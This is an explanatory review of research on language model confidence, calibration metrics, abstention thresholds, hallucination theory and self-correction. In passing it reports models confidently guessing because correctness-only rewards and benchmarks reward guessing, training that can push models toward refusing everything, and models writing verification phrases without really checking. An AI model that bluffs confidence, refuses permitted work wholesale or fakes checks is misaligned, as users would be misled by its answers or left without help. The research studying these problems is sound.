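# Training language models to check their reasoning, judge their own uncertainty and decline unreliable answers

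## What does it mean for a language model to know how sure it is?

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People ask these models medical, legal and technical questions every day, and a wrong answer often sounds as confident as a right one. Researchers have tried to change this by training models to check their reasoning, attach a probability to their answers, or decline when they would probably be wrong. Judging whether this training works requires some background on how models learn to answer questions and a clear idea of what it could mean for a program to know how sure it is.

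### How a model learns to answer

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, and an algorithm adjusts its internal connection strengths whenever its predictions are wrong. The resulting base model has broad information but little training in answering questions. Post-training then prepares it for use, with far less text. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that the open model Olmo 3 7B was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in pretraining and 45 billion, less than 1% as many, in post-training.

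Post-training often begins with imitating example answers, then moves to reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own answers and training makes those with high rewards more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the result, so the reward can be 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Papers call this a binary reward and call the training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A plainer name for the training is correctness-only training.

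Training of this kind helped produce reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A system without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and explained how every line fitted. A reasoning system considered a pencil and a candle, rejected both, and settled on a coffee bean.

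The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from a base model and rewarded it only for correct final answers and for following a required format. The model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition for school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Although nobody taught it a method, its answers grew longer during training and came to include checks and new attempts at the problem.

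The algorithm behind that run, and behind much of the work on confidence, is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the model writes a whole group of answers: 64 in that paper, 16 in the preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Each answer i earns a reward rᵢ, and the algorithm compares that reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

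Here G is the number of answers and Aᵢ is the advantage of answer i. A positive advantage makes every token of that answer more probable, and a negative one makes them less probable. If two of eight answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *RePO* (2025) tries to fix this limitation. The full algorithm also caps the size of each update and usually penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

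A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else doesn't distinguish knowledge from luck. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that this encourages guessing, because a lucky guess earns the full reward and "I don't know" earns the same zero as a mistake.

### Being right, judging it and acting on it

A model can answer most questions correctly and still give no sign of which answers are wrong, or it can give a usable sign and then fail to use it. Three abilities are therefore separate: producing a right answer, estimating how likely that answer is to be right, and acting on that estimate, such as by declining or trying again. Psychologists call the estimating "monitoring" and the acting "control", and *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) organises its review of the field around that pair. According to *Agentic Large Language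 Models* (2026), the evidence for monitoring and control is not equally strong, and a model may carry information about the quality of its answer without reliably using it.

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) tested 20 models on 524 questions. On five of the six tasks, Cacioli asked the model after each answer whether to keep or withdraw that answer. He then measured how much more often each model withdrew wrong answers than right ones. GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, ranked first for accuracy but ninth on this gap. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, ranked 13th for accuracy and second on the gap. Five models kept nearly all their answers, right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew at least 91% of its answers, including on four tasks where it had answered every question correctly.

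The rankings are not very reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked first for selective withdrawal partly because of a 93-point gap on one task of 88 questions. It got 97.7% of that task right, so the gap depends on just two wrong answers. The results support the conclusion that accuracy and self-assessment are different things, but they are much weaker evidence that more accurate models are worse at spotting their errors.

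Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest experiment on whether models act on their confidence estimates, in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*. They asked nine models to estimate their probability of success before and after solving each problem. Models were right more often when their estimates were higher, but they did not consistently reason more or less on the problems they had marked as doubtful. The researchers then wrote a control program around Claude Sonnet 4.6 that used the two estimates to decide whether to accept an attempt or order another. Accuracy over 1,859 questions rose from 48.3% to 56.9%, with no change to the model. Some of that gain came from making more attempts, 2.4 per question on average. But drawing four attempts every time and combining them reached only 53.7%, at nearly twice the cost, so the confidence estimates probably contributed to the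 gain.

A language model "knows" how sure it is, in the limited sense used here, if some number obtained from it rises and falls with its chance of being right. This implies nothing about inner experience. The number may be a stated confidence, written by the model in words or figures, or it may come from the probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens or from how often several sampled answers agree. It may also come from a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read the model's internal activations. Any such procedure outside the answer itself is called a confidence estimator.

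### Missing knowledge and unclear questions

Once a model has written an answer, Damani and colleagues note, that answer is either right or wrong. The probability that it is right describes what a predictor with limited information and computing time can reasonably expect.

Missing knowledge lowers that probability, and researchers call the result epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model trained mostly on English, which will be uncertain in a language with few written texts. More text in that language would help. A model can also be uncertain because the question is ambiguous. Several treaties are called the "Treaty of Paris", so a model that has learned the date of every one still cannot determine which date answers "When was the Treaty of Paris signed?" More training will not resolve this,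 but asking the user a follow-up question would. Researchers call this second kind, which comes from ambiguity or chance in the material, aleatoric uncertainty.

Experimenters often try to isolate one kind of uncertainty. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions because fixed options remove most of the ambiguity, so the uncertainty that remains comes mostly from gaps in factual knowledge. Damani and colleagues took questions that need two particular paragraphs of evidence and deleted one, both or neither. When evidence is missing, the uncertainty doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the model lacks information that general knowledge can't replace but the user could supply.

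In practice, the different kinds of uncertainty are mixed together. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) describes a system that turns clinical questions into database queries. The system's single probability of success covers both the risk of a wrong answer and the risk that the question had no valid answer. One combined probability is enough for deciding whether to answer, but not for deciding whether the better alternative is to search for a fact, ask the user what they meant or call a doctor.

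### Measuring confidence

Suppose a model answers N questions and gives each answer i a confidence qᵢ between 0 and 1. Let oᵢ be 1 if answer i is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and frequency: of the answers given at 80%, 80% are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into M groups of similar confidence, often ten, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups:

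$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

where nₘ is the number of answers in group m, accₘ the share of them that are right and confₘ their average confidence. Zero is perfect.

Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Its usual measure, the AUROC, has a simple reading, which *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) gives: pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and ask how likely the right one is to have the higher confidence. With ties counted as half,

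$$\text{AUROC} = P(q_{\text{right}} > q_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(q_{\text{right}} = q_{\text{wrong}})$$

A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance.

A model can do well on one of these two and badly on the other. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 70%. Its confidence matches its accuracy exactly, so its ECE is 0. But every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5, and its confidence is no help in finding errors. It is like a forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning. Suppose a second model has the same accuracy but gives all its right answers 95% and all its wrong ones 85%. Its AUROC is 1, since a cutoff at 90% would catch every mistake, but its ECE is 0.29, which is poor.

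Real models show the same split. Damani and colleagues trained a model only for correctness on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, and it answered 63.0% of them correctly. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, about what a model would score by claiming 100% every time. For the same answers, the average probability the model had assigned to its answer tokens had an ECE of 0.36 and an AUROC of 0.72. The two signals have nearly the same ECE, but only the token probabilities help identify the errors.

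The Brier score covers both properties in one figure:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(q_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better. A right answer at 70% costs 0.09, and a wrong one costs 0.49. The attraction of this score for training is that honesty pays. If the true chance of being right is p and the model reports q, the expected cost is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term does not depend on the report, and the squared gap is zero only at q = p, so the expected penalty is lowest when the report equals the true probability. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The plain distance between report and outcome is not a proper score. With p = 0.7, reporting 70% gives an average penalty of 0.42, while reporting 100% gives only 0.30, so training on that score would teach a model to exaggerate. The logarithmic score, which is −log of the probability given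 to what actually happened, is also proper, but its penalty has no upper limit.

Because the Brier score combines two properties in one figure, it can hide a large difference between models. The model that always reports 70% has a score of 0.21, and the one that reports 95% and 85% has about 0.22, even though the first model's confidence is useless for finding errors and the second's can be used to find all of them.

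### Coverage and risk

Once a model may decline, accuracy no longer describes it, and researchers use a pair of measures. Coverage, c, is the share of questions the model answers. Risk, r, is the share of those answers that are wrong. If A is the set of answered questions, |A| its size, and eᵢ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one,

$$c = \frac{|A|}{N}, \qquad r = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} e_i$$

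*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a single score can mislead when comparing models that decline some questions. Suppose one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. Out of all questions, the first answers 0.05% wrongly and 4.95% correctly, and the second answers 8% wrongly and 72% correctly. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing when to decline, because the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. Even withholding answers at random reduces the share of all questions answered wrongly. The paper's remedy is to compare the models' risk at the same coverage. If a model has an adjustable cut-off, one can also plot its risk at every level of coverage and take the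 area under the curve (AURC), for which lower is better.

Averages over every cut-off, such as AUROC, can hide poor performance at the cut-off someone needs. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) warns that a strong AUROC does not guarantee reliable behaviour under a strict safety limit. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, with 95 of those at the very bottom of the confidence ranking and five at the very top. The AUROC is 0.95, but the five top-ranked errors are the first answers accepted at any cut-off. The error rate among accepted answers therefore never falls below about 0.55%, which is too high for a hospital that can tolerate only one error in a thousand.

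### When an answer is worth giving

How cautious a model should be depends on what a mistake costs. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a wrong answer lose L points and declining earn 0. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

$$p \times 1 + (1-p)\times(-L) = (1+L)\,p - L$$

Answering beats declining when this is above zero, that is, when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

This is the answering threshold, also called Chow's threshold after a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. When L = 0, as in correctness-only training, the threshold is 0 and answering is never worse than declining. The threshold rises to 0.5 when L = 1, 0.75 when L = 3 and 0.9 when L = 9.

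Suppose a right answer scores 1 point and a wrong one loses L = 3. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, its expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should decline even though the answer is more likely right than wrong. At 90%, the expected score is 0.9 − 0.3 = +0.6, and the model should answer. Declining may also carry a penalty, since somebody else then has to deal with the question. If declining scores d instead of 0, the model should answer when its chance of being right is above (L + d)/(1 + L). With L = 3, changing the score for declining from 0 to −0.2 lowers this threshold from 0.75 to 0.70.

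The rule is optimal only when the probabilities are calibrated, so *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* calibrates its estimates before applying the cut-off. The rule also describes how an ideal decision-maker would act, which a model trained directly on these payoffs may not learn to do. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove that such training can, under certain conditions, push a model towards refusing everything.

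The table below applies the rule with L = 3 to 100 questions. The three models are invented. Each is right on 70 questions and answers whenever its confidence is above 75%. The model in the last row is calibrated on both halves of the set.

| Confidence the model reports | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Questions answered | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on everything | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |
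| 95% when right, 85% when wrong | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 100 | −20 |
| 95% on an easier half, 45% on a harder half | 0 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 50 | +40 |

The model with the perfect ranking scores worst because both of its confidence levels lie above the threshold, so it answers everything. Anyone with a batch of marked answers could see that its cutoff should be 90%. It would then give 70 right answers and no wrong ones, scoring +70. Moving the cutoff can't improve the score of the model that reports 70% on everything, but that model's calibration does prevent a loss, since answering all 100 questions would have scored −20.

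ECE also counts gaps that change no decision. Suppose a model should answer only when it has at least a 75% chance of being right. Reporting 90% when its actual accuracy is 99% makes no difference, because it should answer either way. Reporting 80% when its actual accuracy is 70% leads it to answer when it should decline.

### What would count as a safer decision

A lower ECE or Brier score after training is therefore only indirect evidence of safety, and so is a drop in wrong answers if the model has also stopped answering half the questions. Fewer harmful errors at the same coverage would be more direct evidence. The severity of errors matters because two systems with equal risk can do very different amounts of harm if one makes its mistakes on higher-stakes questions. Even at equal coverage, a comparison doesn't show why one system did better. Zhang and colleagues separate the improvement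 into better answering and better selection of which answers to withhold, and only better selection shows that a model has become better at judging itself.

The other kind of evidence comes from the people who act on the answer. Eusebi and colleagues describe two equally accurate models in clinical triage. One gives low confidence to its doubtful cases, and a clinician reviews them. The other marks a life-threatening case and a routine one as high-risk with equal confidence, and the urgent patient waits behind the routine one. The benefit depends as much on the clinician as on the model, because a low confidence score protects patients only if someone reads it.

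Liu and colleagues cite studies in which better confidence signals improved users' sense of how accurate a model is. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that users made better decisions, since a user can read a confidence figure correctly and still follow a wrong answer. A stricter test would give one group the model's answers alone and another group the same answers with confidence figures, then count the serious mistakes each group makes. When a program acts on the answers, the test would run it with and without the confidence figures and compare the losses.

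## Why does ordinary training produce confident wrong answers?

Researchers call a plausible but false statement from a language model a hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that pretraining makes some errors unavoidable in any model that closely matches its training text, and that later training and testing fail to remove them because both reward guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) revised the argument for the journal *Nature*. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

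### Errors that begin in pretraining

A pretrained model rarely misspells a word, because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text. Birthdays don't follow such patterns, so the model will readily invent a date of birth. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a web page about the preprint, compares the problem to labelling photographs of pets with each pet's birthday, which no algorithm could do reliably, however advanced.

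Kalai and colleagues use a reduction to prove that generating only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from errors. So if nothing in the training data separates true birthdays from false ones, a model that generates birthdays will get some wrong.

The proof divides all plausible statements into a valid set V and a set of errors E, and assumes that the training text contains no errors. It then imagines a test in which half the statements come from the same source as the training text and half are errors picked at random. The model becomes a classifier by a simple rule: call a statement valid if the model would generate it with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. If the classifier gets a share err_class of this test wrong, the share of the model's own output that is false is

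$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with birthdays, where each person has 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, compares the share of the model's output that consists of statements above the cut-off with the share of the training text that does.

The factor of 2 comes from comparing each kind of classifier mistake with what the model generates. If the classifier accepts a false statement, the model generates that statement with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice its weight of 1/(2|E|) in the test. If the classifier rejects valid statements, some of the training text's probability lies below the cut-off, and when δ is small the model puts about the same amount there. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that amount, because each has a probability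 of 1/|E| or less, so the rest must belong to false statements.

Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If a model gave too much or too little probability to the statements above the cut-off, multiplying their probabilities by one constant would improve its predictions, so a flexible enough model should already have learned to make that correction.

Kalai and colleagues use δ to measure a form of miscalibration in what the model writes, not in the confidence it reports. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors but have a large δ, because the training text contains answers. The theorem therefore doesn't make hallucination inevitable. They point out that a system combining a question-and-answer database with a calculator would never hallucinate if it declined all other questions.

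### Why facts seen once matter

A second theorem gives the floor for facts that follow no pattern. It assumes that each question has one right answer, chosen at random and independently of every other question, and that there is only one way to write it. The training data may include "I don't know" but no false answers. Let N be the number of training examples, K the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and s the share of examples that give the only answer in the data to their question. With a probability of at least 99%,

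$$\text{err} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{K} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

The share s matters because it estimates how much the data leave out, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose we remove one example at random from a collection of birthdays. If it was the only mention of that person, the remaining data have nothing about them. So if 20% of the examples are the only mention of a person, roughly 20% of new examples will be about people the model has never read about. The floor comes from these unseen facts, because the model can only guess them or decline to answer.

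With 100 million examples, s at 20%, K at 364 and δ at zero, the second term is about 0.005 and the third about 0.015, so at least 18% of the model's responses are wrong. The theorem also guarantees that some calibrated model has an error rate of at most about 20.1%, so the lower bound is close to the best such a model can do. With only 10,000 examples, the third term is 0.90 and the bound falls below zero, so it doesn't rule out any error rate.

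The bound is also uninformative about facts that appear often. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, which is consistent with the bound. But they are notorious for inventing books and articles, although most publications are mentioned in many places. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the model representing the facts poorly, rather than to rarity. Letter counting is a clearer example of poor representation. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, probably because it receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spells the word out first and reliably gets the count right.

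*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested an earlier version of the bound on very simple models that pick each item in a film record based on the item before it. As the share of records seen once in training went from 0 to 100%, the share of invented records rose from about 0 to about 50%. That is half the increase one might expect, but miscalibration also rose, and the bound subtracts miscalibration from the share of records seen once.

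The researchers fine-tuned small language models on made-up biographies. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training made T5-small overconfident about familiar material and cut its hallucinations by roughly 40%. Late repetition had the opposite effect on two GPT-2 models, which improved only when the repetition came early. This is decent evidence for the direction of the effect but weak evidence for its size in a commercial system, because the models are tiny by current standards and two of the people who proved the theorem reviewed the paper.

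### Why guessing survives later training

Post-training could fix much of this by teaching models to say "I don't know", and it does reduce some errors, such as common misconceptions. Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to grading. Like correctness-only training, a test that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else rewards guessing. If a model doesn't know someone's birthday, it scores higher on average by naming a random date, which is right about once in 365 attempts, than by declining. Web search doesn't change this, since the model still gains by guessing when the search fails.

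Most influential tests use this kind of grading. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten benchmarks from prominent leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, grades replies to real users out of ten. Under its instructions, "I don't know" could still score 3 or 4, below the 5 or 6 for a fair answer containing factual errors.

Benchmarks don't train a model themselves, but developers use the scores to choose data, architectures and algorithms.

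OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show how much an accuracy score can leave out. The first three columns of figures below are OpenAI's, and the last two are calculated from them.

| Model | Declined | Right | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of answers given | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 54% | −4 |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 76% | −51 |

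Ranking by accuracy alone puts the older o4-mini ahead by two percentage points, even though it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer lost one point, both models would score lower than a program that declined every question, so even the more careful model guesses too often for that penalty.

Some of the drop in errors comes from answering fewer questions. But a rerun in the *Nature* article, which calls the newer model GPT-5-mini, suggests that the model also chooses well which questions to answer. With no instructions about scoring, it answered 37% of the questions and got 43% of those right. When told to always make its best guess, it answered almost all of them, but its overall accuracy rose only from 16.0% to 21.8%. If its accuracy on the questions it had already answered stayed about the same, it got only about 9% of the previously declined questions right.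 Under the same instruction, o4-mini got 20.2%, so the accuracy ranking reversed, with GPT-5-mini ahead.

Accuracy scores can also discourage developers from adopting a fix that reduces wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues had four models answer each SimpleQA question twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from about 28% of questions to 9%, but right answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. The other three models lost accuracy too, so all four would have moved down on most leaderboards.

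### What reinforcement learning does to confidence

The incentive to guess explains why a model answers when it is unsure, but not why it also expresses high confidence. A model could guess every time and still report an accurate probability for each guess. Yet post-training often makes a model's confidence less accurate too.

An early example is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's probabilities for A, B, C and D closely matched how often those answers were right. After reinforcement learning, they matched much less closely.

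Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, propose an explanation for why models start out well calibrated. Pretraining uses the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule. If a model gave 70% of its probability to answers that were right only 60% of the time, it could improve its score by shifting some of that probability elsewhere. Training should therefore remove the mismatch when the model can easily predict its own answer. To test this, they sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share in the largest group as the model's confidence.

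Across more than 650 evaluations, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with under a billion parameters. Many post-trained models were not, and most of those were overconfident. In one family of models built on Mistral-7B, the version trained only to imitate example answers stayed fairly well calibrated. Further training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which doesn't use a proper score, made calibration much worse in another version.

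Training that rewards only correctness can make models more overconfident. Ma, Wen and colleagues (*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way, using GRPO, and tested it on a 2024 mathematics competition. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its calibration error, counting only the groups where confidence exceeded accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The test was narrow, and most of the overconfidence predated this training.

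One explanation is that training gives the highest reward to a model that always produces a correct answer. The model can achieve this by putting all its probability on one correct response, and it gets no extra reward for keeping alternatives open. On an unfamiliar problem, it may put just as much probability on a wrong response.

Reinforcement learning may also hurt a model's ability to tell hard problems from easy ones. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compares versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained in different ways on the same mathematics problems. The AUROC of confidence measured before reasoning averaged 0.526 for the version that imitated correct worked solutions, barely better than chance (0.5). It averaged 0.320 for the version that learned from a right-or-wrong reward, which tended to be more confident about the problems it went on to fail than about those it solved.

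Part of the harm to calibration may come from GRPO rather than from reinforcement learning in general. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to predict the probability that switching off a gene would strongly affect a cell. They rewarded its predictions with the logarithmic score, which gives the highest expected reward for honest probabilities. GRPO still produced an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.29, while two other algorithms produced 0.04 or less with nearly the same accuracy.

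GRPO caused the overconfidence by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Once most of a model's predictions are above 50%, the rewards vary more when the event fails to happen than when it happens. Dividing by the larger spread shrinks the penalty for overconfidence. When Bereket and Leskovec removed the division, the ECE fell to 0.036. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce good probabilities if the reward scores them and the algorithm doesn't distort that reward. A correctness reward scores only the answer, and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) concludes that calibration needs its own training.

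However, *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports that reasoning models state their confidence more accurately than other models, and that their accuracy in doing so improves as the chain of thought progresses. Ordinary models also improved when the researchers showed them three examples of slow, exploratory reasoning, which suggests that the reasoning itself produces the benefit. The two sets of results are compatible, because a correctness reward may raise confidence while longer reasoning gives the model more information to base it on.

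Longer reasoning doesn't improve every measure of confidence, though. Nakkiran and colleagues found that it made base models underconfident on mathematics. On easier problems, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right but made up much less than 100% of the sample. The researchers measured agreement between answers rather than the confidence a model states, which may be why the findings differ.

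### Telling the model what a mistake costs

Kalai and colleagues propose "open-rubric" evaluation, which states the scoring rule in the question. For example, an evaluator might tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses 3. Giving 1 for a right answer, 0.75 for declining and 0 for a mistake sets the same threshold, because subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3.

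Some exams, such as India's engineering entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT, have long penalized wrong answers. The new part is telling the model what the penalty is, so that one model can adapt and do well under every scoring rule. When the penalty is hidden, a cautious model does best under some rules and a bolder one under others.

Kalai and colleagues also want open rubrics in the benchmarks that developers already care about, such as SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix software bugs. Separate hallucination tests exist, but few leaderboards include them. When they stated the scoring rule in their own trial, checking two answers against each other improved all four models' scores, so developers would no longer lose points by adopting this check.

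### Would better scoring be enough?

One objection is that many hallucinations are not caused by missing facts. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. Across eight model set-ups, the error rate on 2,925 questions ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. In many of these errors, the model had correctly answered the relevant factual questions when asked them separately.

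Hu and colleagues also describe a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, apparently because short distances are so often associated with walking, without accounting for the need to bring the car. On 500 similar everyday questions, four models each made between 18 and 182 mistakes. The questions were designed as traps, so these rates don't show how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use. But the mistakes show that a model can have the right information and fail to use it.

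This doesn't contradict the theorems, which set a minimum error rate and allow for other causes of error. The preprint lists several, including errors in the training data, unfamiliar questions and problems too hard to compute. Misleading associations are a bigger difficulty for the remedy, a penalty for wrong answers. A model that follows one may have high confidence in its answer, and the penalty favors declining only when confidence is low.

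A penalty for wrong answers gives a model a reason to decline, but not the ability to tell which answers are doubtful. OpenAI replies that knowing one's limits can be easier than knowing the answers. For example, a small model that knows no Māori can decline every question in Māori. OpenAI concedes that a model that knows some Māori has a harder job, because it has to work out how confident to be. Most questions put to a capable model are of this harder kind. The calibration of base models gives OpenAI's view some support, at least for short answers. However, even with open rubrics, which state the penalties in the prompt, the four models in the *Nature* article were so overconfident that they scored below zero under the heavier penalties.

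Kalai and colleagues accept that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so ordinary questions are more realistic in that respect than open-rubric ones. The right penalty for a wrong answer also depends on the setting, because inventing the meaning of an acronym is less serious than inventing the weight limit of a lift. Their three categories of right, wrong and declined leave out hedged answers such as "I would guess".

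*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) agrees that training pipelines will keep damaging calibration until evaluations measure it. This is a plausible prediction about how companies would respond to new scoring, but the experiments so far test only models. The SimpleQA figures suggest that leaderboards influence what developers release but don't fully determine it. OpenAI released a model that made about a third as many errors as its predecessor, and accepted a slightly lower accuracy score, while most leaderboards still rewarded guessing.

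## Does training a model to check its own reasoning make its answers more reliable?

A penalty for wrong answers helps only if a model can tell which of its answers are doubtful. One way to find out is to review them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested whether models could find their own mistakes this way when simply told to. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and then answered again with access to that review. The models had no feedback on whether their first answers were right, and no calculator or search engine.

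Accuracy mostly fell when models reviewed their answers. GPT-4 solved 95.5% of a sample of 200 school-level word problems at first, 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. The first drop amounts to only eight problems, but three other models also got worse, and rewording the review instruction didn't help. One of the largest drops was for GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in that test often look relevant, so an instruction to reconsider leads the model to switch to one of them.

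Earlier papers had reported large gains from the same procedure. Some had used the answer key to decide when to stop, so the model couldn't change a right answer. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on the word problems, but this method only works when the correct answers are already known. Another paper had started with a vague instruction and given a more detailed one at the review stage. Moving the details into the first instruction raised the starting score to 81.8%, higher than revision had reached, and revision then lowered it to 75.1%.

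Huang and colleagues also argue that a fair comparison must account for how many answers each method generates. A debate between three copies of a model used nine answers per question and reached 83.0% accuracy, while taking the most common of nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

### Repaired and spoiled answers

Suppose a model gives 100 answers and 70 are right. When it reviews them, it corrects 9 wrong answers but makes 5 right ones wrong, leaving 70 + 9 − 5 = 74 right. Of the 26 answers that are now wrong, 21 were wrong before the review and 5 became wrong because of it.

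Let A be the accuracy before the review, r the share of wrong answers that the review repairs, and s the share of right answers that it spoils. The accuracy afterwards is

$$A' = A + (1-A)\,r - A\,s$$

so the review helps only when A is below r/(r + s). In the example r is 9/30, or 30%, and s is 5/70, or about 7%, which puts the break-even point at about 81%. A model with the same two rates that started at 90% would repair three answers, spoil about six and end near 87%. Stronger models therefore have to be much more careful about leaving right answers alone, because they have more of them to lose.

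Users also can't tell from a higher score which answers are still wrong. In the example, a changed answer is only a weak warning sign. Assuming the model never replaced one wrong answer with another, 9 of the 14 changed answers are right (64%), compared with 65 of the 86 unchanged ones (76%). Declining all 14 would cut the error rate among the remaining answers only from 26% to 24%, and would discard nine right answers.

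### Rewarding only the final answer

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the usual example of a model that learned to check its work without being told to. Its reward covered only the final answer and the format, but its training algorithm, GRPO, reinforces every token of a successful answer. If a few answers in a group happen to include "wait", go back and find a mistake, they are correct more often than the rest, so training makes the "wait" and the steps after it more probable. Over thousands of updates, checking that was once occasional can become common.

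The preprint *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the count of ten reflective words, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and surged after step 8,000. These counts are weaker evidence than they look because answers grew much longer over the same period, which would raise the raw count of almost any word. DeepSeek also doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, close to when "wait" surged. In addition, the pretraining data already contained much mathematical reasoning, including some answers written by OpenAI's models, so the training may have amplified a habit the base model already had.

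A rule that rewards the model when its final answer matches a key is hard to game, but it scores only that answer. A correct answer earns the full reward even if the reasoning behind it was bad, or if the model wrote "let me verify this" and then just repeated itself.

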